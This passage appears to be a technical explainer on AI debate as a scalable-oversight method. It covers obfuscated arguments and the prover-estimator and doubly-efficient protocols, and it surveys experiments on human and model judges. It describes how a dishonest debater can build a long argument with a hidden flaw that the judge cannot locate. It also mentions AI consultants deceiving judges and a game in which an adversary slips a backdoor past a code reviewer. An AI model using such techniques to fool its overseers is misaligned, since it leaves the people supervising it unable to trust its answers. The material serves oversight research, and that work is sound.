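Lechner and colleagues first consider debaters that cooperate to learn the truth, with the Responder raising objections only to help. They define the debate learning dimension using a tree of everything the debaters could do and the least helpful verdicts that a possible judge could give in reply. They prove that this dimension equals the smallest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomness. If the dimension is infinite, such debaters cannot guarantee any limit.

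Debaters that compete can do much worse. In one example, the same question comes up every round and the Proposer chooses between two arguments. The judge always gives the correct answer after the strong argument, but accepts whatever the Responder says after the weak one. A Proposer that chooses at random has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder keeps agreeing with it, the Proposer wins every round and gets no signal that its answer is wrong.

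A Responder that tries to minimise its losses in the worst case has no reason to object. In the worst case, the Proposer is always right and argues perfectly, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Going along is therefore as good as any other strategy by this standard. Lechner and colleagues propose using regret instead, which for the Responder means the number of rounds it lost minus the number it could not have won. They prove that

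$$M \le R_P + R_R$$

where $M$ is the number of mistakes and $R_P$ and $R_R$ are the regrets of the Proposer and the Responder. In the example, a Responder that minimises regret always objects, and the expected number of mistakes falls from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

Minimizing regret does not always solve the problem. In a second example, competing debaters with the best possible worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The competing Proposer keeps guessing at a question even after the judge has revealed the answer. This doesn't raise its worst-case regret, because other questions are unpredictable enough to cause just as much regret. But a Proposer that remembered the answer would have equally good worst-case regret, so the example shows only that competition can allow this failure.

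Mistakes by the judge can also cause disproportionately many mistakes by the learner. In ordinary online learning, the learner is shown the answer after each prediction, and if $k$ of those answers are wrong, it makes roughly $k$ more mistakes, plus a number that grows more slowly. In learning from debate, $k$ mistakes by the judge can cause the learner's mistakes to grow in proportion to $k$ times the debate learning dimension, even when the debaters cooperate.

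In another example, the judge's errors hide the truth completely. Cooperating debaters choose their arguments at random, and a reliable judge gives the correct answer three-quarters of the time. If the debaters always predict the most common past verdict, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if a random third of the verdicts are always wrong, the judge gives the correct answer in only $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the rounds. The verdicts then carry no information, so the debaters can do no better than guess.

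## When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

In the bus-lane debate, Bob could win because at every level he knew which of Alice's answers was wrong. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters showed that a debater can know an argument is false without knowing where the error is.

### The OpenAI experiments

The physics debates that led to cross-examination were part of a series of experiments that Beth Barnes and a team at OpenAI began in 2019, with people in place of models. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one problem, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. A judge who didn't know the answer had up to ten minutes to read the debate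 and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

The first debates, in free text, were unreliable even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. The team worked out how the dishonest side was winning, changed the rules to prevent it, and ran more debates. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the problems they had fixed:

| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
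|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | The debate continues on one disputed claim at a time |
| Used vague terms and decided later what they meant | Cross-examination |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a little of the debater's score |
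| Overstated its confidence | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities |

The last change was necessary because a debater who says 99.99% when the right figure is 98% will look like the better forecaster 98% of the time.

The honest debater sometimes still couldn't find the flaw in a dishonest argument. An early sign of this problem came when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. The honest side knew that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. The honest side was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, even though Barnes had written both arguments.

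The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge anyway. But the judge would then have been weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to avoid.

### A thousand steps and one flaw

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when it meets these conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
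- The argument is so large that a simple search would probably miss the flaws.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob's honest estimate is that each step has a 99.9% chance of being sound. Multiplying these estimates gives

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

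so a judge who treats them as independent will give the whole argument about a 37% chance of being right. Bob knows that the true chance is zero, but separate estimates for each step cannot express this. Attacking a single step doesn't work either. Whichever step the judge examines, Alice calls it certain and Bob calls it 99.9% likely, and 999 times out of 1,000 the step turns out to be true.

Such arguments are easy to build. To defend a false claim $F$ in formal logic, Alice picks a statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true and claims both that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. The second claim is false if $A$ is true, and the first is false otherwise. Barnes and Christiano show how to keep splitting each claim so that exactly one piece is always false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 pieces, and Alice doesn't need to know which one is false. The team could also build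 obfuscated arguments in ordinary language for all the physics questions they were studying.

### Why doubt alone cannot win

Bob can truthfully say, "I know there is a mistake, but I can't say where." However, a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, sound argument. In both cases, the judge would see a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other says is flawed somewhere. Rules that reward this claim would therefore let dishonest debaters defeat sound arguments, but rules that ignore it let obfuscated arguments win.

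Sometimes the judge can still tell the honest argument from the dishonest one. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long, has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows whether a number has such factors without finding them, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there are no factors below $X$ and none above it. Nobody can say which of these two claims is false without factoring RSA-2048. But the honest debater may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in the short proof would be easy to find, while a missed factor would not. Barnes and Christiano therefore doubt that this particular example would be a problem for debate.

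The physics arguments gave judges no such clue. Honest arguments were also long and depended on many claims. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' disagreements about individual claims were small, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

A reader of the post suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. But an expert's suspicion may rest on experience, such as a feeling that a particular approach to a physics problem tends to get messy. The expert can be right to trust that feeling and still be unable to justify it to a layperson.

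This problem undermines much of the original hope for debate, because the PSPACE result holds only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. Later researchers have tried to extend debate to both kinds of argument, by having Alice write out the whole argument for Bob to search and by requiring arguments that can survive a few errors.

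### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which neither the honest debater nor the judge needs an unrealistic amount of computing power. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the entire argument, in steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob reads all of it and gives the location of a mistake, if there is one.
3. The judge checks only that location.

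If the argument takes $T$ steps, an honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than $T$, and the number of human judgments stays constant. The debaters also need to know how people would judge the other steps, which they predict from their training. An honest debater who follows the procedure wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The 1,000-step argument fails under these rules if a person could judge each step. Bob checks all 1,000 steps, finds the false one and shows it to the judge, so Alice gains nothing from not knowing where the flaw is.

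But a "step" may need a long argument of its own, as with the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors below $X$. Alice then has to write out that argument too, and can't. She should fail if the claim is false, but she also fails if it is true and she knows it by a shortcut that people cannot follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument that is short in a form an AI can judge can be impossibly long in a form a person can judge. Doubly-efficient debate therefore suits problems where people could check the full solution if they had enough time, such as a long legal contract.

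Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover human judgments that vary from person to person. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice estimates that 75% of people would call a particular study flawed. If Bob objects, a sample of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the argument continues with the study included or excluded, so that neither debater can choose a convenient outcome.

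This version has a further requirement, because small errors in many estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which an error in the estimates can grow in the final answer. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than $K$ points. The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$. When all 1,000 steps must hold and people are nearly certain of each one, $K$ is close to 1,000. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would then need about 20 trillion human judgments, whereas asking one person about each step would take only 1,000.

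### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Alice go back to revealing only part of the argument. Bob now assigns probabilities to Alice's claims instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show that a probability is wrong. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
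2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
3. The rules compare these new probabilities with Bob's earlier probability for the whole claim. If they are inconsistent, Alice earns a reward for having predicted the direction of the discrepancy.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate then repeats steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim.
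5. At the bottom, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if Alice called its direction correctly, and loses that amount otherwise.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a yes or no, drawn at random according to Bob's first probability, matches her answer.

Suppose Alice splits the false 1,000-step argument into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again. Bob knows that the argument is wrong, so he gives it a probability of 0. One of the ten parts must contain the flaw, but he can't tell which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks one, and Bob gives each of its ten parts a 99% chance. She picks again, and he gives each of the ten steps 99.9%. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so Alice earns nothing from the consistency checks.

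At the bottom, Alice can say that 99.9% is too low. This earns 0.001 if the step is sound, which happens 999 times out of 1,000, and costs 0.999 if it is the false one. The average gain is

$$0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0$$

Alice gains no advantage from the flaw being hard to find, because Bob wins without finding it, by expressing the right amount of doubt about each part of her argument.

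In code review, likewise, a reviewer who can't find a bug may still know where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. The programmer then has to supply enough evidence to overcome the doubt.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can give probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth on average. Their proof starts with a Bob that assigns every outcome equal probability, corrects those probabilities whenever Alice could detect an error, and shows that only a limited number of corrections are needed. Each correction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure, and training would have to find a suitable Bob some other way.

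The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time.

### Stability

Bob can use the same strategy against a true argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps are sound and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob again gives the whole argument a 0% chance of being correct, then gives 90%, 99% and 99.9% to successively smaller parts. His doubts about the individual steps together are enough to reject the argument, but Alice can expose an error of only 0.001 in any one step.

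Prover-estimator debate therefore guarantees success to an honest Alice only if the argument is stable. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability that any one subclaim has the wrong answer. A split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$ and however the errors depend on one another,

$$P(\text{the combined answer is wrong}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole.

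For 1,000 steps that must all be true, $\rho$ is 1,000. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is false, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being false, but the conclusion is certain to fail. Suppose instead that a conclusion depends on whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. For the conclusion to be certain to fail, each favourable study must have at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are.

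The first version of the 2025 paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrected the definition and the proof.

The payoffs depend on the level of stability that the rules assume. In a debate with $d$ rounds of splitting, the rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so that exposing Bob's error late in the debate makes up for earlier losses. An honest Alice with a stable argument, and subclaims that Alice can answer, then earns on average at least

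$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

If Alice answers only a fraction $a$ of the questions correctly, a good enough Bob can limit the average reward to about $a$ times that amount. Developers could therefore use the average reward to estimate how often Alice is right.

With three rounds of splitting and an assumed $\rho$ of 2, Alice should earn 0.0625 for a sound argument. The fragile 1,000-step argument earns 0.001 against the doubting Bob, hardly more than the obfuscated one. Setting $\rho$ to 10, the true value for each ten-way split, would restore Alice's advantage, but the expected reward would be 0.0001. Developers would then need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, about as many as if Bob picked steps at random.

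The protocol therefore rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because Bob can resist a false argument even if it is unstable. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being exactly right. The drawback is that some correct answers lose even when both debaters know they are correct.

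The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular question may be wrong. It assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds a good response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### Whether better rules can solve the problem

Irving, who worked on both protocols, told Reed in 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." Irving thinks any form of scalable oversight, not just debate, may run into it once people can no longer reliably supervise the models, because a model may be able to find evidence for a claim but not the stronger evidence against it. In amplification, for instance, a person may split a question into sub-questions that the helper cannot answer.

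In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that improves on prover-estimator debate but still does not cover fragile arguments. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks one subclaim to debate further or shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and the claim is true if most of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers Alice cites must not support it. Checking one cited paper at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and checking eleven independent picks has a more than 95% chance. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper could overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him object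 without doing so.

Bob no longer needs to produce probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the true ones, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee also applies to every individual question. Over $d$ rounds, Bob has at least a $1/\rho^d$ chance of reaching a flaw. With 99 papers or subclaims at each of three levels and a $\rho$ of 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64, even though the full tree has 970,299 endpoints. Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching the lie.

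The 1,000-step argument still loses, because Bob can object to its sensitivity whether or not the argument is true. Li and colleagues prove that better rules alone cannot avoid this problem. If the best available way of splitting a claim has sensitivity $\rho$ at every step, any protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to find a flaw reliably. The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the protocol can obtain people's verdicts but cannot use knowledge of how they reach them. A protocol that used such knowledge might need fewer queries.

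Removing the second debater doesn't help with fragile arguments either. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols in which one model proves its answer to a judge who makes only a few spot checks. One group requires the answer to stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. Another protocol drops this requirement but needs the source of the judgments to have a precise mathematical structure.

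Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human mistakes but does little for the 1,000-step argument. If three people judge each step, two wrong answers on the same step, out of 3,000 answers in total, can still change the result, so a judge would need even more spot checks to find them.

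### How common stable arguments are

The value of these protocols depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions either have delicate arguments, such as mathematical proofs, or rest on a lot of noisy evidence, as in much of science. Debaters could then write the delicate parts as proofs for a computer to check and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

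UK AISI, whose outline of a safety case for debate relies on stability, expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater usually has to interpret the question before presenting evidence, and a wrong interpretation invalidates everything that follows. In the bus-lane debate, Alice might begin by deciding which streets count as having new lanes. If that decision was mistaken, all the evidence Alice then gathered would be about the wrong streets.

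UK AISI suggests that accidental mistakes of this kind may do less harm than deliberate ones, because a dishonest debater would choose the mistake that helps it most. A protocol that only had to prevent deliberate mistakes might therefore work with less stable arguments. In its 2025 agenda, UK AISI said this idea still needed a formal proof. It also called for experiments on whether instability is a problem in practice and whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI models.

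## What experiments with debate judges found

Theorems about debate assume strong debaters and a judge who rarely makes mistakes. Since 2022, researchers have run debates to measure how often human and model judges pick the right answer. In most of these experiments, the debaters were people or existing models following instructions, and they were not trained on the judges' verdicts.

The researchers know the right answer to each question, and they compare the judge's accuracy after a debate to a baseline, usually the judge answering alone or a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Human judges' accuracy rose by anywhere from nothing to 28 percentage points, while some model judges became less accurate. Debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see.

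### From no effect to a large one

The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about short stories in the QuALITY dataset. Each argument came with up to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the full story. Seeing the quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the argument for the wrong answer.

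In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the group added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and the quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

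In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could show short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost points for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

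This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, because GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges that an opponent added little. When it acted as a consultant for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges chose it only 74% of the time.

Michael and colleagues also found that in 46% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. More skilled debaters and a minimum number of rounds might prevent many of these mistakes. But in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would make that problem worse.

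Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got models to debate well enough to help judges. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system used the one it rated most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story. Human judges were right 60% of the time alone and 88% of the time after a debate. Those who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

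In the same study, a model judge became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. The judge became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. This is encouraging for debate, since training models on a judge's verdicts would reward persuasiveness.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results extend beyond short stories. It used nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. In three tasks the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate beat both consultancy and the judge alone for all but the weakest judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, everyone had the same information. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks,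 but it did little or no better than the judge alone.

Three later studies also used no hidden story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who already had strong views. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and logic puzzles. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges on the same claims.

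| Study | Judge | Debaters | Task | What the judge could not see | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | People | People, one argument each | Questions about stories | Nothing, but had only 90 seconds | Story and quotations | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | People | People, with counter-arguments | Questions about stories | Nothing, but had only five minutes | Story and quotations | 72.2%, against 74.8% |
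| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Questions about stories | The story | Consultancy | 84%, against 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | Questions about stories | The story | Consultancy | 78%, against 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Questions about stories | The story | Consultancy; judge alone | 88%, against 78% and 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | A model | GPT-4 Turbo | Questions about stories | The story | Consultancy; judge alone | 76%, against 54% and 48% |
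| Kenton and colleagues | Four models | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Three tasks with a source text | The text | Consultancy; judge alone | Better than both, except for the weakest judge |
| Kenton and colleagues | Four models | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Six other tasks | Nothing | Consultancy; judge alone | Better than consultancy; little or no gain over the judge alone |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | GPT-4o | Claims about COVID-19 | Scientific sources supplied to the debaters | Consultancy | 70.1%, against 60.0% |
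| Elasky and colleagues | Five weaker models | Five stronger models | Programming and logic | Nothing | Consultant that chooses its own answer | Gains of 7 to 16 points on three pairings, none on two |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claims about science and technology | Nothing | Same judges before the debate | 57.6%, up from 41.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Eight models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claims about science and technology | Nothing | Same judges before the debate | Mixed |

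### Why quotable evidence matters

Debate can help more easily when the judge can't see the story, because the judge starts out close to guessing and almost any true information is useful. A verified quotation is evidence that a dishonest debater can't fake, like the pixels in Irving and colleagues' photograph game. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

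Some of the gains may therefore come from debaters finding the right passages rather than from the judge weighing arguments. The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues supports this reading, since judges benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments. In Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a source text, giving the judge the text worked better than any debate.

Hiding a text from the judge only partly models the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. A student who can't follow a mathematician's proof usually has the full text but lacks the skill to understand it. Future models will probably reason better than their judges as well as have more information. They will also know things from training that they can't trace to any source, and so can't support with quotes in a debate.

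### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues studied a judge that is less capable than the models it judges, with no text hidden from it. A stronger model, the proposer, answers a question and argues for its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the answer and either agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it assesses as false, and both can win.

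The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. A program could check every answer, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic.

The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for wrong answers and one for right answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers the judge caught with the share of its objections that were justified. A judge that accepts every answer gets zero for wrong answers, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 50%. The researchers also read a sample of the judges' responses to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer for itself.

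| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, without a critic | Judge checked for itself, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
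| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic was better in the three pairings where debate helped, and about as good as the judge in the other two. Second, the judge has to treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairings tended to summarise the critic, and checked less for themselves once a critic was present.

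Debate's success depended on whether the critic could check answers better than the judge could. In all five pairings, the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate still failed in two.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score after a debate came within three points of the critic's own. This suggests that the judge mostly took on the critic's ability and added little to it. The main benefit was a drop of 7 to 10 points in how often judges accepted wrong answers, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake in training, because it rewards the faulty reasoning behind the answer.

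Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges of full debates 94% to 99% of the time on the successful pairings. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. In theory, extra rounds let debaters narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. But models that were never trained to debate may not know how to use the extra rounds, and these answers may have been simple enough for one objection to settle the matter.

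The two conditions are still a hypothesis, because the study tested only five pairings. In every pairing, the conditions either both held or both failed, so the study can't separate their effects. A developer could still test for both before using debate, by measuring whether the critic does better than the judge on questions with known answers and by reading the judge's responses to the critic.

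### Judges who already hold a view

In most of the story experiments, judges had no reason to prefer either answer. Rahman and colleagues instead chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics, then asked them to judge specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one or both sides using scientific sources.

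Debate raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference. They improved by 6.9 points after a debate and got 7.5 points worse after a consultancy. Sceptics improved with both methods, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

In consultancy, a single consultant often changed judges' minds, and more often toward the right answer than away from it. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant was right, and judges who started out right gave up the right answer 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong.

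*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that with one AI persuader and no opponent, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. Confidence was also a poor guide to who needed help, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

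Carro and colleagues tested debate on obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of their judges started with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed. They then judged a more specific claim, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and judged the claim again.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but part of it may be a drift back towards 50%, because the debate group happened to start lower. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing, so a developer could not use one such verdict as a reliable label.

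Judges were right more often when they were confident. Of the judges who read a debate on the claim they were judging, 61.3% were right. Among those who reported at least 75 out of 100 confidence, 74.0% were right. Khan and colleagues found a stronger link between confidence and accuracy. When they discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. Developers could train only on confident verdicts, but they would probably discard the hardest questions.

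Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the difference was not significant. Debate may correct a person's broader belief as well as their view of the claim debated, but the experiment was too small to tell.

### Juries

If judges make different mistakes, a vote can cancel some of them out. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is then right with probability

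$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

Majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. With three judves who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. A jury therefore helps only if the debate has made its members right more than half the time.

Carro and colleagues grouped human judges' answers and calculated what a vote would have decided. Simple voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave confident judges more weight, voting was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

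Discussion did not help in the same way. In a separate condition, small groups read the debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. People who discussed the debate with two AI models improved slightly, but not significantly.

Juries made up of models gained little from debate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold either a true or a false belief about the subject, voted correctly about 54% of the time after a debate, not significantly more often than before it. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three, probably because copies of one model make many of the same mistakes.

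Making the copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three that did not need to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

Panels that mixed different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds explains the better results.

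### What happens as the gap grows

An oversight method that works with today's models may fail when the model is much more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success changes with the gap in ability. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and an adversary, and studied four games:

- Debate
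- Mafia, a party game in which hidden traitors try to avoid detection
- Backdoor Code, in which the adversary tries to slip a deliberate security hole past a reviewer
- Wargames

They rated the players with Elo, a system best known from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the adversary has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The overseer has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal, a 9% chance when 400 points behind, and a 1% chance when 800 points behind.

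A model's Elo rating in a particular game depends on its general ability, which also has an Elo rating. Over part of the range the relationship is roughly a straight line, and the slope shows how much extra general ability helps in that game. If the two sides are evenly matched and the adversary then gains 400 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9% when the adversary's slope is 1, but only to 44% when the slope is 0.1.

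How much intelligence helped each side varied greatly between games. In Backdoor Code, being smarter helped adversaries a lot and overseers hardly at all. In Debate, smarter overseers did better, but smarter adversaries gained almost no advantage. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight method should favour the overseer from the start and reward the overseer's intelligence more than the adversary's.

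They also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, Debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given Elo gap, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen model became stronger.

The flat slope for dishonest debaters may not last. Developers have trained current models to be honest, which Kenton and colleagues warn may make them worse at defending false answers. A model that had practised deception might benefit far more from extra intelligence than the fitted line suggests.

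### Whether consultancy is too weak a baseline

Many of the positive results compare debate with a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who trusts the consultant then does no better than guessing, so almost any method that presents both sides could look good by comparison. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

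Michael and colleagues deliberately chose the consultancy setup as a worst case of training on human approval, but it is too pessimistic as an estimate of how people do with an ordinary helpful model. It can also exaggerate the advantage of debate when the judge is gullible. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the model judge used by Khan and colleagues believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which would explain why it was only 54% accurate.

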